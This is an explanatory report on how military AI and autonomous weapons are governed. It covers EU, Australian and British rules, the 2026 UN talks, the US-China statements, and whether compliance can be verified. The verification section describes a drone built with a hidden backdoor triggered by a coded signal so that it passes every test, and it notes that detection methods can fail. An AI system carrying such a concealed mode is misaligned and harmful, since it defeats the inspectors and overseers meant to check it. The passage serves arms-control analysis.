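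ENAAT also points out that the Commission excluded no companies from the fund's 2021 call. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because ENAAT means exclusions under the EU's general financial rules, which are for reasons such as fraud or grave misconduct. Even if the Commission rejected no weapons projects, that would be hard to interpret, because the screening might be lax or companies might know the rule and leave forbidden designs out of their proposals. The Commission could help settle the question by publishing how many proposals went to a full ethics assessment and what conditions it then imposed.

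The EU has changed the fund's rules twice since 2025, mostly to make them simpler and faster. The first set of changes, in December 2025, opened the fund to Ukraine but did not alter the ethics screening or the exclusion of autonomous weapons. In a bulletin published while these changes were going through Parliament, ENAAT (2025) complained that the EU was selling off "environment, health and ethics" for the benefit of arms dealers.

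The second set began with the European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), a package of proposals to amend several defence laws. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to shorten the fund's paperwork for small companies and give priority to excellence, quality and efficiency when choosing projects, according to Agence Europe's *‘Defence Omnibus’*. Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *EU Parliament and Council agree on new rules to streamline defence*, also reported lighter controls on permits and public procurement. The package has since become law. In *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law*, The Good Lobby objects mainly to new licensing rules, which it says will make it harder for governments to track where components for drones and autonomous systems end up.

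None of these reported changes removes the exclusion, though it is less clear whether the package altered the screening. The exclusion may be at greater risk when the fund expires at the end of 2027. Any successor fund will need its own exclusion, and governments that have watched drones transform the war in Ukraine may be less willing to accept one.

### How far a funding condition reaches

The fund spends about €1.35 billion a year on average, while EU countries spent some €343 billion on defence in 2024. But the fund's conditions also affect money from other sources. The EU normally pays at most 20% of the cost of a prototype, although bonuses can raise this. If a prototype costs €50 million and the EU contributes €10 million, the whole project has to meet the EU's conditions, including the work paid for by the €40 million from governments and companies.

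Companies can get around this by dividing the work, for example by using EU money to develop navigation and target recognition, then national funding to add an autonomous attack mode later. They own what they invent in EU-funded research, and the regulation leaves arms exports to national governments. To prevent this, the Commission would have to restrict later uses in its funding agreements, which member states might see as interference in their defence policy.

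A funding condition is therefore easier to adopt than a ban, partly because governments give up less. Its main value may be as a precedent. Governments that have accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" in an EU law will find it harder to argue that the phrase is too vague for a treaty.

### Australia's workshop and its three tools

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the government's defence laboratory, tried to give engineers a practical method instead of a prohibition. In 2019 it held a workshop in Canberra with the air force and a research centre for autonomous systems, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) explains that participants posted claims online about what military AI should or should not do, attached evidence for or against each claim, and rated one another's evidence. The organisers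 encouraged them to post claims they doubted and gave a prize for the best contributions.

The organisers sorted the results into five areas: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. They noticed that existing sets of ethical principles often conflicted, so they produced three tools instead of writing another set. The defence department published the tools in February 2021.

The first is a checklist of six tasks. A project team describes where the forces will use the AI, what kinds of decisions it will support, and how it will work with its operators and resist misuse. The team also names its ethical framework, brings in suitable experts and plans tests.

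The second tool, a risk matrix, turns these general answers into specific tasks. Suppose a team is developing software to stop a missile from hitting a hospital marked with a red crescent. Devitt and colleagues suggest that such AI could prevent some human errors, such as the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. One row of the matrix might cover tests on emblems that are dirty or partly hidden, and another might cover an enemy who paints a red crescent on an ammunition truck. Each row would list the steps, the deadline, the expected result, the person responsible and the progress so far.

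Naming a person for each risk makes it harder for a team to identify a problem and then forget it. But under the instructions, teams estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of ignoring an issue. A danger to civilians may not threaten a project's objectives, so a team that took this wording literally could rate it low.

For larger projects above some level of ethical risk, the contractor would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. It would cover how people will control the system, which legal and ethical specialists advised on it, how the system's actions can be traced, and how the contractor will supervise its suppliers. Military lawyers could use the plan in the legal review of every new weapon that Australia must conduct under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The plan was potentially the most powerful of the three tools, because the defence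 department could have made it a condition of a contract. However, the published version was a draft without official approval, and it did not define the level of risk that would require a plan.

### What became of the Australian method

The method never became binding policy and, according to its first page, does not represent an official position of the defence department. When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it, an air force leader suggested trying it on Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed jets. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied it to an "envisioned" command system. Such a test can show whether the method's questions make sense, but not whether they would have prevented an accident.

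In March 2026 Australia adopted the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an official policy for all its military AI. It requires lawful use, adherence to five ethical principles, and controls that match the risk. The policy does not list the 2021 method among its related documents, and its headings look much more like those Britain's defence ministry adopted in 2022 than like the method's.

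| US principles, 2020 | Australian method, 2021 | British principles, 2022 | Australian policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility | Responsibility | Accountable |
| Equitable | – | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Traceable | Traceability | Understanding | Explainable |
| Reliable | Trust | Reliability | Reliable and secure |
| Governable | Governance | – | – |
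| – | – | Human-centricity | Human-centric |
| – | Law | – | – |

The British and Australian policies deal with law separately, so the gaps in the last row do not mean that they ignore it. The Australian policy also echoes the US principles, for example in asking staff to exercise "judgement and care" and in testing AI against "well-defined" uses. The Australian department names two civilian government documents as its models, but the policy also draws on those of Australia's closest allies, according to a summary of The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026). On this evidence, Australia's own defence scientists had less influence on the policy's wording than other governments did.

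The method's discussion of explanations cites DARPA's Explainable AI programme, then warns that some explanations make people trust a machine too much. The citation is clear evidence that US research reached Australian defence scientists. But the method was advisory, and the official policy that followed five years later doesn't mention the programme.

The 2026 policy does contain some firm duties. An identifiable official must be accountable for each AI system at every stage. Staff must document any transfer of that role and seek legal advice as early as possible when a weapon uses AI. But the accountable official decides how much human control is appropriate, and the policy's examples of control arrangements include machines working with other machines. The Conversation's article describes the policy as more like a statement of intent. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster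 than it can govern it* calls for set points at which an AI system that advises commanders must wait for human review.

### Who wrote Britain's rules

Britain's main rule is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It explains how staff must apply the five British principles in the table. A civilian government unit helped write those principles, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes, and a panel of outside experts also advised on them. One of the ministry's directors general owns JSP 936, and the ministry's AI policy unit and the Defence AI Centre manage it. The document does not name its drafters.

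The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, visibly influenced at least one passage of JSP 936. Under the directive, training data should be relevant to the task, complete, accurate and balanced. Balancing the data can mean including extra examples of rare objects so that the model learns to recognise them. A footnote credits the list of properties to a 2021 paper by Rob Ashmore of Dstl and two academics. A citation attached to a matching definition is much better evidence of influence than anything that connects a DARPA programme to a US rule on autonomous weapons. The influence was modest, however, because the directive only recommends these properties.

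Dstl also works on AI assurance, or how to justify trust in a system. Its *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* is a short guide for partners and suppliers. The software company Kainos says it has worked with Dstl to try out the ethical principles in rapid AI experiments for the Defence AI Centre. Such experiments give the ministry a chance to find out which requirements are practical.

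In November 2024, the government created a separate body for AI security, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with about £8 million in initial funding. It brings together intelligence agencies, Dstl, universities and companies to study attacks on AI and the use of AI in cyber attacks. The laboratory could not have shaped the first published version of JSP 936, which appeared the same month. Its findings might affect later versions, since the directive requires teams to analyse threats such as poisoned data and misleading inputs but gives few details on how to test for them.

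### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

In the directive, "must" means an action is compulsory and "should" means it is good practice. Some related duties differ in whether they are compulsory.

| Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Assess ethical risks at the start and after major changes | Have an ethics manager and independent checks for large or risky projects |
| Use separate data for training, testing and final verification | Collect the verification data separately, where possible |
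| Test the AI in its intended conditions, at their limits and beyond them | Provide evidence that the tests were sufficient |
| Check that foreign AI used by British forces meets British policy | Check, as far as possible, that foreign partners will use British AI in line with that policy |

Teams must also identify everyone a system could affect, including the people it might target, and withdraw the system if it behaves unacceptably. These duties apply to research at every stage. In the United States, by contrast, DARPA's experiments usually come before the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

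The directive relies on testing to show how well a system performs overall and how much risk remains. It does not require an explanation for every decision an AI makes, because this may be impossible with machine learning. It sets no general limit on the remaining risk. A team using AI for a task previously done by a person may argue that the AI is no more likely to fail than the person was. That standard is sensible for planning a lorry's route, but less helpful for a weapon that does something no person could do at the same speed.

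### How the level of approval is set

Each use of AI gets a risk rating that determines who must approve it. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, and moderate and minor risks stay with the command or agency concerned.

The rating depends on the risk that remains when all safeguards work as intended. Suppose a drone sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks, and its developers rate this risk as severe. They add a step in which an operator checks each target and rate the remaining risk as moderate, so approval moves from the top of the ministry to the army. If tired operators later approve almost every target without looking closely, the safeguard has failed, but the senior officials who might have questioned it never saw the proposal. The directive reduces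 this danger by requiring continued monitoring and giving special attention to AI that helps destroy targets. Even so, ministers would be safer if a project's initial rating, before any safeguards, decided who approved it.

The word "must" is also less strict than it sounds. The directive's introduction calls it an "aiming point", because many of the tools teams need do not exist yet. A team that cannot comply may adapt a requirement if it assesses and manages the extra risk. This flexibility is realistic for a new technology, but an outsider cannot tell from the directive alone which requirements a particular weapon has met.

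### Putting JSP 936 into practice

By October 2025, 17 commands, agencies and other defence bodies had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Dstl has one too. Each body must submit a yearly statement, with evidence, on how it is following the ethical principles. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the ministry said the effort was at a "formative stage".

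Money and skills are the obvious constraints. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record the remark "Responsible AI is not free". In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight problem areas in applying the JSP 936 directive, including how much evidence is enough and how people work with AI. They concluded that the directive was a good foundation but needed better methods and guidance, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary of their report. The Defence AI Centre has tried to fill part of this gap with a practical handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon recommends to suppliers as a guide to the evidence the ministry expects.

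The ministry buys much of its AI from suppliers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that 26 companies have places on a £900 million scheme to help the army make decisions with AI. JSP 936 tells ministry teams to require suppliers to prove their competence, and to document where all training data came from. Contracts can therefore extend the directive's requirements to companies outside the ministry, much as the EU's funding agreements do. This works only if the ministry will reject a useful product when its maker cannot supply the evidence.

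### What is known about China and India

India's main military research body, the Defence Research and Development Organisation, has an AI and robotics laboratory in Bengaluru. In October 2024 India's most senior military officer launched a framework for judging whether the armed forces can trust an AI system. It covers reliability, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy. The public announcements do not make clear whether the framework's tests came from a research project, or whether the forces would have to reject a weapon that failed them.

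Even less is public about China. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has a Science and Technology Commission that foreign analysts often compare with DARPA, but it does not publish comparable programme budgets or test results, so outsiders rely heavily on purchasing notices. Researchers at Georgetown University studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. These contracts show what the forces want to buy, but not how Chinese laboratories test a weapon's safety or whether a bad test result has ever stopped a weapon. China's government told the UN in 2021 that weapons should remain under human control, but no public evidence shows whether its military researchers helped shape that position.

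## International talks on military AI and what research agencies bring to them

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 member states gave a group of experts two years to draft an international text on autonomous weapons, but could not agree to make it binding. The UN General Assembly, a US-led declaration and a series of summits also deal with military AI. Governments make the decisions in each case, so research agencies have to contribute their findings through national delegations or invited experts.

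### How the UN text lost some of its technical requirements

The CCW's members created the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

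The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, called on states to test the weapons in realistic simulations, give operators understandable displays, and limit where, for how long and against what a weapon operates. It also called on them to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through "real-time machine learning". By July 2026 the draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The ICRC urged governments to keep these requirements.

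US and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft UN agreement in the final session, *The Washington Post* reported from documents and three people familiar with the talks (NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026)). According to InternetUA's summary, over about 15 hours they cut the requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", that people consider ethics when using them, and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

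Public statements from the following week support part of this account. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. It did not name them. The United States said the group simply needed more time on some issues, such as when to review a weapon that someone has modified. France listed the technical details of testing among the subjects still missing.

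The text still prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Limiting a weapon's effects does not necessarily make it reliable. For example, software can confine a drone to a ten-kilometre square without making it any better at telling a tank from a tractor. A lawyer could still argue that the rule implies reliability, because nobody can anticipate what an unreliable weapon will do. An explicit reliability requirement would have avoided that argument and given military testers something to measure.

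### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. At the conference's midpoint, the coalition raised its count to 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

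The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the wording is detailed and matches the published result. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it proposed only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

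The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because the committee that the General Assembly told in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime did produce a treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's experts will draft for two years before governments decide whether the text is binding. A government that dislikes the draft can therefore wait and insist on a voluntary text at the end.

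The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair, because the group can now write an instrument instead of a list of possible elements, but Russia and the United States can still veto its final form.

### The General Assembly, the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

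No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second resolution a year later led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported the 2023 resolution.

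These resolutions are not binding, but a majority in the assembly could start treaty negotiations without the consent of the military powers. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore have to choose between the CCW, where Russia and the United States can block an agreement, and the assembly, where the two countries cannot block a treaty but can ignore it. South Korea, South Africa and India warned in September against moving the work out of the CCW.

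The United States offered a voluntary alternative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It covers military AI in general, including software that is not part of a weapon. Governments that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, test systems throughout their life cycles, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but neither Russia nor China had. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version opened for endorsement in November 2023 did not.

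The declaration creates no secretariat, inspections or penalties. Its influence depends heavily on its sponsor, the United States, which has since told the Pentagon to rewrite the domestic directive that takes much the same approach.

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. A similar number backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, support fell to 35 of the 85 countries that attended. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed the text, but the United States and China did not endorse it.

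The US refusal weakens the usual argument for voluntary agreements, that major powers will accept them more readily than a treaty. The 2026 text set out principles such as human responsibility for the use of AI weapons and clear chains of command, and it asked governments to share information about their oversight only where national security allowed.

### Should there be new law?

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written on the assumption that people would choose targets. The law places duties on states and individuals, not machines, so it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when a weapon does something its commander did not foresee. Austria also fears that without common rules, each country will interpret the old ones in its own way. A treaty could replace this uncertainty with a few clear limits.

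Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that the law of war fully covers weapons that use AI, that people must control them, and that each state should decide how to control them. This position has some merit, because deliberate attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal with any weapon, and a new treaty would not necessarily make anyone obey. But existing law does not set a number of test runs, a maximum area or a time limit for an autonomous weapon. If each state fills in those details itself, other governments have little basis for objecting to its choices.

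Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. The United States also wants governments to work out how that law applies and to share good practice. It proposed specialised subgroups on legal and technical questions and said that voluntary exchanges would help build trust. Such work could adapt to new technology faster than a treaty, which may take years to amend. India also wants a place to discuss how countries apply the agreed elements at home, and it warned against stigmatising the technology.

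A country that follows good practice voluntarily can stop when it becomes inconvenient, most likely during a war. Countries break treaties in wartime too, but a treaty makes violations easier to identify and usually requires a government to withdraw publicly before it can escape its obligations.

China does not fit neatly into any of these camps. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. A weapon would qualify only if it was lethal, operated without human intervention throughout, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and could evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up much. In September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" next step.

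### Control and judgement

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many supporters of a treaty adopted it. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. These similar phrases are compatible with very different rules.

A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no influence over it afterwards. Control usually also requires the person to understand what the weapon is likely to do, limit its use accordingly and, in many versions, be able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), called users' understanding of a system "a key component of meaningful human control". Neither "human judgement" nor "meaningful human control" has an agreed definition, so it is easier to compare specific proposals.

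The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can become or stop being a lawful target depending on how it is used. It may be carrying soldiers now and taking children to school an hour later. The table compares the ICRC's proposals with the US standard in the 2023 directive.

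| What the weapon does by itself | ICRC's proposals | US standard |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and attacks tanks in a small, empty area for 40 minutes | Allowed | Allowed after review |
| Finds and attacks enemy soldiers | Banned | Allowed after review if it can comply with the law of war |
| Finds and attacks buses that enemy troops have been using | Banned | Not banned outright, but very hard to justify |
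| Attacks anything that moves in a town | Banned | Already illegal |

The main disagreement is over autonomous weapons that attack soldiers. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering, and fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire them. Its proposal would prohibit them even if a commander had studied the area and found no civilians there, whereas the US standard could allow their use based on that commander's judgement.

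The UN report uses both words in the phrase "control and human judgment". At the September meeting, Italy explained that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". According to another UN transcript, Turkey stated before the report's adoption that these terms set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Supporters of either approach can therefore accept the text without changing their position, which helps explain how the group reached consensus.

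### What Trump and Xi agreed, and what they put in writing

On 19 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over the word "negotiate", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

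Bessent's versions of the agreement differ in scope. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, the agreement would cover a single drone choosing a single truck. If it covers only major operations, thousands of drones could choose their own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring them to be in control. The Pentagon's current directive requires more than the weakest version.

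China's written account differs again, and it quotes no joint commitment on weapons. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, and the wording could apply to any use of AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

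Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when the White House put in writing that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi could make a similar promise when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, although Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

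Their September agreement may prove more useful in a crisis. It provides for a channel to handle AI-related incidents and for faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a drone attacked a ship because of a software fault, the drone's owner could quickly say so, but the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

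### Military research in the conference room

Military-funded research featured in the Geneva talks from the start. In May 2014 the organisers invited two scientists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, to debate whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war. Arkin was a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Army Research Office, which pays for basic research, had funded his work on an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack a robot proposes against rules taken from the law of war and blocks any that break them. He argued that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, since they do not feel anger and need not fire first to save themselves. Sharkey, a computer scientist, replied that no machine could make the necessary distinctions between civilians and fighters.

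Arkin favoured a moratorium on the weapons until researchers could show that the machines met the standard. Governments still make the argument about possible benefits but have not adopted the moratorium. Russia said in September 2026 that autonomous weapons already offer big advantages for protecting civilians. Its diplomats could have reached that view without Arkin, because armies had long made the same argument for precision-guided bombs.

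US diplomats have also used defence research as evidence. In a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States cited the Air Force's automatic system for preventing collisions with the ground, which the Air Force Research Laboratory had helped to develop. The system takes control of a fighter that is about to crash, then returns control to the pilot. The example supported the US argument that more manual control does not always mean better control. The argument is good for that kind of emergency, where everyone agrees that the aircraft should not hit the ground, but weaker for choosing targets, because people may disagree about the right outcome.

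In both cases there is documentary evidence that funded research entered the discussion, but not that it produced a provision in the 2026 text.

On the last day of the September session, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as "a particular formation", and not a general class of targets from which the weapon selects. The Pentagon's policy office drew almost the same distinction in its 2023 directive, using the example of a formation of tanks. The phrase was not in the UN draft of December 2025. The transcript does not name the country that proposed it, but the resemblance makes US policy a likely source. Nothing connects the distinction to a DARPA programme.

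Expert advice more clearly influenced the Political Declaration, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", methods that staff can audit, and the ability to disengage systems that show unintended behaviour. All three closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which took most of their wording from the Defense Innovation Board. The Pentagon advisory panel's recommendations therefore reached dozens of foreign governments, though they did not rest on one agency's experiments.

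Experts from outside the armed forces also compete to supply wording for the talks. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the ICRC offered its own text on the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons during the September 2025 session, and that delegations discussed it the same week. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a paper Brazil submitted on a robotics standard from the engineers' association IEEE. A defence agency that keeps its results secret loses this kind of influence to organisations that publish.

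US negotiators helped to remove references to predictability and reliability from the UN text, even though the Pentagon has made "reliable" one of its five ethical principles. A shortage of research does not explain the deletion, since DARPA has spent years studying why AI fails and how to test it. The negotiators may have feared that an enemy would call every malfunction a breach of an international standard, or that courts would interpret such terms more strictly than engineers do.

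Weapons that learn in use raise a similar tension. DARPA's AI Forge report concluded that the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, while the UN draft of December 2025 would have stopped machine learning from significantly changing a weapon's mission without human intervention. The two positions can coexist, because a drone could learn to recognise new camouflage without giving itself new targets, but engineers would have to show that one does not lead to the other. France said in September that the experts still needed to discuss limits on such changes.

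Research agencies could contribute more in 2027 and 2028 if the expert group sets up the technical subgroups the United States proposed. Delegates will need to know what a realistic test includes, which software changes should require retesting, and how well operators understand the systems they supervise. DARPA's work on air combat and ethical benchmarks has produced relevant evidence, some of it public. SABER's findings on deception would be at least as useful, but the Pentagon has good reason to keep the details secret.

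### Could one country check another's weapons?

The CCW has no inspectors, and no current proposal would create a strong inspection system for autonomous weapons. Verification is much easier for large missiles, which inspectors can count. Two drones may look identical even though one waits for an operator's approval and the other attacks on its own, and the difference may be a single software setting.

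The tools that agencies have built to test their own systems would help only partly. GARD's testbed is public, so two rivals could agree to run the same tests. Suppose inspectors give a drone 300 randomly chosen scenarios and it never attacks without permission. A drone that failed in 1% of such scenarios would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the inspectors could be fairly confident that this drone's true failure rate in them is below 1%.

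This calculation assumes that the drone behaves in the test as it would in war. The Pentagon can usually trust its own engineers on this, but a rival government cannot trust them. A government that wanted to cheat could add a hidden mode activated by a coded radio signal. The drone would then pass 300 scenarios, or 300,000, without revealing the hidden mode. TrojAI's researchers looked for such hidden behaviour with full access to each model, but found no method that worked in every case. Foreign inspectors would probably have less access and face a more determined opponent.

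Giving them full access would create a different danger. Anyone with a copy of a model can search for inputs that fool it, so a country that shared its drone's model to prove the drone was lawful might also show an enemy how to defeat it. Manufacturers would also want to protect their trade secrets. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the UN report requires states to share source code or training data. The December 2025 draft only encouraged governments to exchange their practices for legal reviews, and it recognised limits for national security and commercial secrecy.

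Software updates make inspections out of date. Inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the approved software, which is a short code computed from the file. The code changes if anyone alters even one character, so inspectors could detect a different version by computing the hash again later, without reading the program. But they would need to be sure that the drone was running the file they had checked. If the manufacturer issued an update every two weeks, they would also have 26 new versions a year to test. Exempting small updates would not solve the problem, because changing one setting can remove the need for human approval.

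A more practical approach is to check individual attacks after they happen. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would give a hash of the record to an international body straight away but keep the record secret. If another country later made a credible accusation, the army would show the record of that one attack to inspectors, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since.

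This would reveal far less than handing over the weapon's software, and it would make it hard to invent a human decision after a disaster. It would not prove that the army recorded events honestly at the time or recorded every attack. A record of someone pressing "approve" would not by itself show whether that person had time to think. Inspectors could compare the time of the approval with the time the target appeared on the screen, and a long series of approvals, each made in under a second, would be hard to defend as human control.

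A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak, though there is reason to expect some cheating. The CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without creating an inspection system, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. Autonomous weapons are useful in many kinds of fighting, which probably makes them more tempting than blinding lasers. Governments are therefore likely to want better evidence of compliance before they give up autonomous weapons.
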